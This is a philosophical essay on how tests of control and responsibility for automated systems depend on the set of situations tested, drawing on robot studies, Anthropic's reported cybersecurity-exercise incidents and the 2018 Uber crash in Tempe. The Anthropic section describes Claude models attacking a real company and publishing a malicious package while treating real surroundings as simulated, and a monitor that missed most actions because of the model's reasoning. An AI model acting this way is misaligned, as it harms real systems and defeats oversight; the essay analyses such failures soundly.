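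The largest improvement is in following new instructions. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, trained a model that reasons in words before each movement. On new tasks in familiar scenes, it succeeded in 57.4 per cent of attempts, compared with 0.75 per cent for an older model that had learned by copying demonstrations. It also succeeded in 60 per cent of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot, although it had trained only in simulation and never on that robot. So the collapses of 2025 do not show a permanent limit on what robots can do. But a robot that carries out new instructions slightly more than half the time is still far from reliable enough for a hospital.

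### Exercises that reached real computers

In 2026, AI agents faced a change in conditions that their testers had not planned. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found four incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises to measure how well the models could attack computers. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. It was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it access. One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

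This case resembles that of the raised hand. An unlocked system in a sealed simulation is a target, and breaking into it hurts nobody, but on the real internet the same system belongs to someone, which is a reason to leave it alone.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, since the models had been given false information. By September it had changed its mind. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), also by Anthropic, concludes that the models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they pursued the task recklessly.

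Part of the evidence comes from a procedure much like Fischer and Ravizza's, in which researchers restarted a model from the middle of an incident, changed the evidence in front of it and checked whether it acted differently. Stronger signs that the surroundings were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the terms used for people, it was receptive to the reason on much weaker evidence than it needed to be reactive to it. Claude Opus 4.7, the model that attacked the company with the matching name, did respond to a different reason. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

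A third model stopped on its own after working out that its target was real, which the July account described as an encouraging sign. But when researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually continued the attack. Only these reruns showed that its good behaviour in the actual incident was partly luck.

Anthropic could not find a single cause. It suggests that models may lean towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because much of their training takes place in simulations. If so, "this is a simulation" was similar to the snow example, in that the assumption was nearly always right in training. Anthropic's tests before release had not included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added some. In one of them, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer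 models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

Those figures are hard to interpret because the new tests are simulations too. The newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A tester can't responsibly release a model into real companies to find out what it would do there. All safe tests therefore share a feature that real use lacks, just as all the wolves in the training pictures had snow behind them. More realistic simulations narrow this gap, but the tester can't be sure they close it.

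### Stopping when the situation is unfamiliar

One objection to including situations unlike the training data is that if a test of control covers every possible situation, every system will fail it, and the test can't help us decide which systems to allow on the road. Nobody responds well in every situation, and a driver who would skid on ice can still be in control on a dry road. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that in an open world nobody can predict precisely how a system of people and AI will behave over time.

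This is right about a version of the test that requires the system to do the correct thing in every unfamiliar situation. But designers can instead require the system to recognise that its situation is unfamiliar, and then stop or ask someone. A driver who comes to a flooded road for the first time doesn't need to know how deep the water is, as long as she notices that she doesn't know and stops. A system that stops is responding to a reason, because the fact that it may be about to do harm without understanding the situation is a reason to hold back.

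Recognising that a question can't be answered can be easier than finding the right answer to one that can. *RobustMAD* (2026) tests AI assistants that inspect products for defects, and includes questions that nobody could answer from the picture. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recognised 97 to 99 per cent of these, although it judged only about 76 per cent of defects correctly when the question needed specialist knowledge. A small open model, Phi-3.5-Vision-Instruct, recognised about half of the unanswerable questions. Unanswerable questions and unfamiliar situations differ slightly, but both require the system to detect that it has no good basis for an answer.

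The requirement is harder to meet when the situation looks familiar. A husky on snow would not trigger a warning from the snow classifier, because half its training pictures contained snow and all of those were labelled "wolf". Mythos 5 had plenty of warning signs, but it produced reasons to discount them.

Another part of the human-machine system can notice the problem instead, but it may make the same mistake. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring programs on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the program flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning kept describing the surroundings as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A much simpler check, such as an alarm that goes off whenever a supposedly sealed exercise connects to the internet, doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the surroundings.

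False alarms limit how cautious a system can be. Suppose 1 situation in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a car stops in 97 per cent of those but also in 2 per cent of familiar ones. In 100,000 situations it would stop correctly 97 times and needlessly 1,998 times, or about twenty needless stops for each correct one. Passengers would soon look for a way to switch the feature off. Stopping can also be dangerous, as on a railway crossing, so the designers need a safe way to stop as well as a way to recognise when to stop.

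Even so, I think the reply is stronger than the objection. The test should include unfamiliar situations but use a different standard for passing them. The system should do the right thing in familiar situations, but in unfamiliar ones it could also pass by stopping safely or asking for help. For example, a driver who had never encountered ice would pass if she pulled over when the road began to shine. The tester should also report how often the system stops unnecessarily.

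Anthropic's experience suggests that developers can train for this, though they may be reluctant to. One version of Mythos 5 was trained on deliberately impossible tasks, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The company released a version without this training, partly because its employees found that version more usable. It now regards that decision as a mistake.

This kind of training makes the test harder to run. Once a developer has trained a system on stilts and dragon costumes, good results with them show little about how the system would handle a brass band on a float. The tester has to keep whole kinds of situation out of the training, not just particular examples. Yang and colleagues did this by training a model on pictures containing some misleading cues and testing it on others. Its accuracy rose from about 35 to 78 per cent, though it did somewhat worse on ordinary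 questions. The skill therefore carried over to cues that the model had not met in that training, but the researchers had already thought of all of them.

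## How does the verdict change when the set of situations changes?

A car may stop for everyone on an ordinary street but fail to stop for a child in a cardboard dragon costume at a carnival. Adding the carnival to the test might leave the car's result unchanged or turn a pass into a failure, depending on whether the tester requires at least one right response, a right response every time, or a certain proportion of right responses.

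### One, all or a proportion

If a system passes by responding correctly in just one situation, adding situations can help it pass but never make it fail, because each is another chance to succeed and failures don't count against it. Fischer and Ravizza set this standard for acting on reasons, and Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, applies it to language models. She argues that people should make agreements with advanced AI systems instead of trying to control them, and she lists this weak form of reasons-responsiveness as one of five features of a digital agent. She thinks current models arguably show some responsiveness because they have to weigh honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness against each other, much as a person does when a friend asks for an opinion of his mediocre novel.

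She is probably right by this standard. Suppose a model praises every bad novel it receives. It still passes if there is one possible conversation in which it would point out a hole in the plot because the author is about to send the book to a publisher. We learn almost nothing from this pass about what the model will say to the next author. The standard may help to distinguish agents from tools, which is Sekatskaya's purpose, but it is too weak for a test of control. It also gets easier to meet as the tester adds situations.

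McKenna would require a person to act on good reasons in more than one possible situation, but in a narrower range than the one in which she recognises them. He admits, crediting Alfred Mele, that specifying the right range is "a tall order".

If every response has to be right, adding situations can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse. The town minibus, which needs 20 metres to stop at full speed, fails once the tester adds a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead. Anyone who sets this standard therefore has to keep the set small or leave out situations where nobody could prevent the harm, as UN Regulation 157 does with unpreventable collisions.

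Fischer and Ravizza's standard for *recognising* reasons, which requires an understandable pattern, doesn't work in either of these ways. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini 2008) illustrates it with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. She would recognise that $5 million was too much to pay, but not that $6 million was. She would pass a test that stopped at $5 million, but adding the higher price would make her fail. Adding more prices might make her pass again, for example if her responses showed that she misreads every 6 as a 0.

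When the tester requires a proportion, each addition pulls the score towards the system's performance in the added situations:

new score = (1 − *w*) × old score + *w* × score in the added situations

Here *w* is the weight of the added situations in the enlarged set. The score rises if the system does better in the added situations than its previous average, and falls if it does worse. The size of the change depends on *w*, which the tester has to choose.

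### A proportion of what?

Philosophers have used proportions to explain dispositions such as fragility. In *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, Manley and Wasserman (2008) propose that an object has a disposition if it would respond in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of cases. They argue that a weak spot, which they call an Achilles' heel, causes problems for any definition that relies on a single conditional, such as "a fragile object would break if someone dropped it". For example, a heavy stone ornament with one weak corner might stand on a shelf at such an angle that it would land on that corner if it fell. It would break if someone dropped it now, but it isn't fragile, because it would survive most falls. The proposal also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another, since it may break in a larger proportion of falls.

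If a car brakes for pedestrians everywhere except beside one unusual road sign, we would still say that it is disposed to brake for pedestrians. But if its one accident happens beside that sign, the car would fail almost every case in a test that covers only the situations closest to the accident.

It is hard to say what counts as a single case. Vetter (2012), in *On linking dispositions and which conditionals?*, argues that each case has to be maximally specific. "Someone drops the glass" covers falls onto pillows and falls onto concrete, so it describes many cases. On her view, each case is a complete possible world with the object (here, the glass) marked in it.

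Nobody can count complete possible worlds, so a tester has to take samples, and how she samples partly determines the result. Suppose pedestrians step out 5 to 40 metres in front of the minibus, which stops in time if they are at least 20 metres away. If the tester spaces her samples evenly by distance, the minibus succeeds in 20 of the 35 metres, or 57 per cent. She could instead cover the same pedestrians with samples spaced evenly by how tall they look in the camera picture. A pedestrian looks twice as tall at 20 metres as at 40, and eight times as tall at 5 metres as at 40. If the height at 40 metres counts as 1, the samples run from 1 to 8 and the minibus succeeds only between 1 and 2, which is 14 per cent of the range.

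### A shuttle with a remote supervisor

Weights matter even more when a test combines different kinds of situation. For example, a driverless shuttle might have a supervisor who watches it from an office and can stop it. Its makers know how often it meets each of four classes of situation and how often the shuttle and supervisor together respond correctly. The tester starts with ordinary trips and adds the other classes one at a time.

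| Class added | Share of use | Right responses | Running score, weighted by share of use | Running score, classes weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trips | 90% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Rest of the ODD | 8% | 98% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Supervisor not paying attention | 1.5% | 60% | 99.1% | 86.0% |
| Conditions absent from training | 0.5% | 30% | 98.8% | 72.0% |

If one right response is enough, the shuttle passes whichever classes of situation the tester includes. If every response has to be right, it fails even if she includes only ordinary trips. If the pass mark is 95 per cent, it always passes when she weights the classes by share of use, but with equal weights it fails once she includes situations with an inattentive supervisor.

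Weighting situations by their share of use is attractive because it predicts how many mistakes people will encounter. In 10,000 situations, the shuttle would make 9 mistakes on ordinary trips, 16 in the rest of its ODD, 60 while the supervisor wasn't paying attention and 35 in conditions absent from training. Of these 120 mistakes, 95 come from just 2 per cent of the situations, but the overall score hardly reflects that concentration. Even if the shuttle responded wrongly in *every* situation in that 2 per cent, it would still score 97.75 per cent and pass.

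Equal weights ensure that rare situations still affect the average, but the score then depends on how the classes are divided. If the manufacturer splits ordinary trips into twenty routes, each with 99.9 per cent correct responses, there are 23 classes and the equally weighted score rises from 72 to just over 95 per cent, so the same shuttle now passes.

The tester could also weight situations by how serious a mistake would be. Suppose she thinks mistakes are worse when the supervisor isn't watching or the conditions are new, since nobody is likely to correct them. The shuttle scores 95.4 per cent and passes if she counts each of those situations five times, but scores 94.6 per cent and fails if she counts each six times. She couldn't work out which weight is right by measuring the shuttle.

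It seems better to set a pass mark for each class, so that a good result in one can't make up for a bad result in another. With a mark of 95 per cent in each class, the shuttle passes on ordinary trips and in the rest of its ODD, and fails in the other two classes. Splitting up the ordinary trips no longer helps the manufacturer, but merging classes would. If it counted trips with an inattentive supervisor as ordinary, the combined class would score 99.2 per cent and pass. So the tester still has to settle the classes before she sees the results. She may also want different marks for different classes.

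### Rare mistakes and blind spots

However the tester chooses the weights, the shuttle will make a mistake on about one ordinary trip in a thousand. Sripada raises a puzzle about such mistakes with the example of Fei, who is doing a demanding psychological task over many trials and is deeply committed to doing it as well as she can. She is so reliable that she counts as responsive to reasons on every trial, but she will occasionally get one wrong. Since she was responsive on that trial too, theories like Fischer and Ravizza's seem to imply that she is morally responsible for the mistake. Sripada finds this highly counterintuitive and calls the problem the fallibility paradox.

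Changing the set of scenarios won't solve this problem. As long as the pass mark is below 100 per cent, somebody can pass and still make mistakes. If the tester raises it to 100 per cent, Fei fails, which implies that she wasn't in control even on the hundreds of trials she got right. That is just as hard to believe. Sripada also considers whether a different mechanism might operate on the trials she gets wrong. But a defender of the theory would need evidence for this besides the mistakes themselves, or he would be arguing in Heering's circle.

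The puzzle is less troubling for the company that runs the shuttle than for Fei. Fei can't choose to make no mistakes, but the company could have chosen not to run the shuttle. If it knew that one response in a thousand would be wrong and decided that the service was worth the risk, it has to answer for that decision, as Porter argues about error rates that people knowingly accept. The supervisor is in Fei's position if she watches carefully all night and misses one alarm, but not if she has put on a film.

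Mistakes can also be systematic. Todd and Tognazzini imagine a man called Tony who slaps you to amuse his friend. Tony can recognise that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but he can't recognise that yours is a reason not to slap you. He seems to meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, since he recognises reasons in many situations and can act on them. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he couldn't see. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that Tony's pattern of recognition is too strange to count as understandable. But then he wouldn't be responsible for slapping anyone else either, even though he knows he shouldn't. Todd and Tognazzini consider adding a requirement that the person be able to recognise the reason that was actually present.

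Suppose one shuttle, like Fei, makes one random mistake in a thousand crossings. Another, like Tony, always fails to detect people pushing bicycles, and meets one such person in a thousand crossings. Both get the same score, but someone pushing a bicycle is far safer in front of the first. To tell the shuttles apart, a tester has to report results for each reason separately, and after an accident she has to include the reason that was present that day.

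### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and it was travelling at about 70 km/h. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the system and take over in an emergency, was in the driver's seat. The road was dry, the street lights were on, and the nearest marked crossing was 116 metres away.

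Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), it then classified her as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
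| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object by turns | along the next lane and standing still by turns |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not allowed for people who cross away from marked crossings. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's movements only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

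The system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then did nothing for a second. Uber had programmed this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car gave Vasquez no warning during that second. By then, the hardest braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, so the system was designed only to sound an alarm and slow down gradually. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began, and on that road it could stop from its current speed in about 21 metres once the brakes were fully on. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so without the delay the car might still have hit her, but probably much more slowly than the actual 63 km/h.

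Vasquez had been looking down for about five seconds and looked up roughly one second before the impact. The NTSB found that she spent 34 per cent of the drive, not counting stops, looking towards the bottom of the centre console, and that her phone was streaming a television show throughout. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers disputed part of this, saying that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another.

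Uber had removed safeguards that might have saved Herzberg. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. About five months before the crash, Uber stopped putting a second employee in each car. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. In those they did check between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

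### Four verdicts on one crash

The first set contains situations close to the actual one, in which the street, the software and Vasquez's habits stay the same, but Herzberg walks a little faster or slower or at a slightly different angle. The software would very probably have failed in most of these situations too, because Herzberg would still have been pushing a bicycle across a road with no marked crossing. But Vasquez looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, so she also kept looking up, and she might have seen Herzberg in time if the timing had differed by a few seconds. The system of car and operator therefore passes if the test requires the right response in only one of these situations, and fails if it requires the right response in nearly all of them.

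This set makes Vasquez look the most responsible. If Coates and Swenson are right, a person is more responsible the closer the nearest world in which she responds well. Vasquez needed only to look up about two seconds sooner, whereas engineers would have needed weeks or months to change the software. But the comparison is unfair to her because, by Lewis's criteria, the closest worlds match ours until shortly before the event and differ mainly in what people did at the last moment. Measuring closeness from the crash will therefore nearly always favour people who made their decisions long before it over whoever was sitting in the car.

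Volvo also simulated the crash with 20 slightly different versions of Herzberg's walk. The simulations had Volvo's own emergency braking switched on and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. These results are evidence about Uber's decision to switch off the emergency braking, but they don't help Uber's system pass, because that braking wasn't part of the mechanism that operated that night.

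The verdict changes if the test covers *the conditions the system was designed for*. Uber restricted its tests in Tempe to mapped routes, speeds of up to 72 km/h, and weather without snow or heavy rain. It allowed driving at night and didn't exclude people who cross between junctions. The crash happened within these limits, so the software on its own fails. But Uber's design also included an operator who was supposed to watch the road with her hands close to the wheel. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard. She would have had a clear view once the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds before the impact, and could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. So the system probably passes narrowly in this situation if everyone follows the procedures. Responsibility then falls on Vasquez, because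 she was the one who didn't follow them.

If the test includes *foreseeable misuse*, it has to include operators on their phones, and the system fails. Uber had good reason to foresee this, because it had already caught 18 people doing it. The NTSB regards long periods of inattention as a typical effect of supervising automation that seldom fails, and it concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk or taken effective measures against it. Vasquez remains responsible for looking away, but the managers who removed the second employee and did not watch the recordings now share the responsibility. Her lawyer made the same argument in court, saying that with one person in the car it was "not a question of if but when".

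The crash fits less clearly among *situations unlike the training data*. Uber's operators often met people crossing between junctions, and the company's training course used motorised dummies to represent them. The system's poor response to them came at least partly from a design decision rather than from a lack of examples. Still, a person pushing a bicycle may well have been unusual for the software, and its repeated changes of classification suggest that it had no good basis for any of them. Uber's system fails even the lenient standard for unfamiliar situations, under which a system can pass by slowing down or asking for help. It assumed that an unknown object wouldn't move, and it sounded the alarm 0.2 seconds before the impact. That failure traces back to the people who designed the software and those who approved it for public roads, not to Vasquez, although she could have compensated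 for it.

So the system fails on situations close to the crash, unless one right response is enough, and probably passes on the much broader range of conditions Uber designed it for. Both results fit the rule that, when every response has to be right, widening the set can't help the system pass. The rule applies when one set contains the other, and here neither does. The situations close to the crash include an operator with Vasquez's habits, whom the design conditions exclude.

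### Approval and blame

Approving a system requires a different set of situations from assigning blame. An approving authority should use a wide set, with ordinary trips, inattentive operators and strange conditions, because it doesn't know which of them will occur on future journeys. A court judging particular people for a past event needs situations close to that event, and has to include the reason that was actually present. It also has to ask what each person knew or should have known at the time, which it can't determine from the system's scores.

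Nobody in Arizona had carried out the first task. Companies could test automated cars there without applying for permission, and cars with a person inside had to meet only the safety rules for ordinary vehicles. The NTSB, which by law doesn't assign blame, recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and have experts evaluate it before granting a permit. This would in effect make foreseeable misuse part of the test for approval.

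The criminal case concerned only the second. In March 2019, Polk (2019), a county attorney who had taken over the file because of a conflict of interest, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. She gave no reasons in her letter, but asked for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen that night". That question is about situations very close to the crash, with an attentive person in the seat. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Meyer, 2019).

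Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in Vasquez's position to respond instantly. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds, which is short but not instant. It may be less reasonable to expect someone to still be attentive after going round the same route 73 times, as Vasquez had. Kozlovski argues that a company can't satisfy the tracing condition just by naming the safety driver as the responsible person. The driver must also be trained for the role, and the system must make it feasible to carry out. Vasquez had the training, but it is much more doubtful that one person could do the job for a whole shift with nobody checking on her.

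The same evidence can matter for one purpose and not for the other. After the crash, Uber changed its software so that it kept track of people when their classification changed, allowed for people crossing away from junctions and no longer delayed braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before impact and avoided Herzberg. This result was a good reason to consider letting the cars back on the road, which Uber did in December 2018 on a 1.6 km loop at up to 40 km/h. But it doesn't show that anyone had control of the March version. At most it suggests that Uber could have done better earlier, if its engineers had the knowledge and time to make the same changes before March.

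Whether the shuttle was approved also doesn't always settle who is to blame when it injures someone. Suppose an authority rejects it because it does badly when the supervisor isn't paying attention, but the company runs it anyway. On an ordinary trip, while the supervisor is watching carefully, the shuttle makes one of its rare mistakes and injures a passenger. The company is to blame for running it without approval, but the weakness that led to the rejection didn't contribute to the injury, and the supervisor did nothing wrong. Suppose instead that the authority approves the shuttle because it scores 98.8 per cent overall, and it injures someone in conditions absent from its training. The approval wouldn't excuse the company if its own records showed that the shuttle got 70 per cent of those situations wrong.

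Finally, Kozlovski distinguishes accountability, which makes someone a fit target for blame, from answerability, which belongs to whoever is in a position to explain or justify what happened. Vasquez could explain why she looked away, but not why the car delayed braking for a second or why the software was unable to predict that a woman would cross the road where she did. Only people at Uber could answer for that, whether or not any of them had committed a crime.
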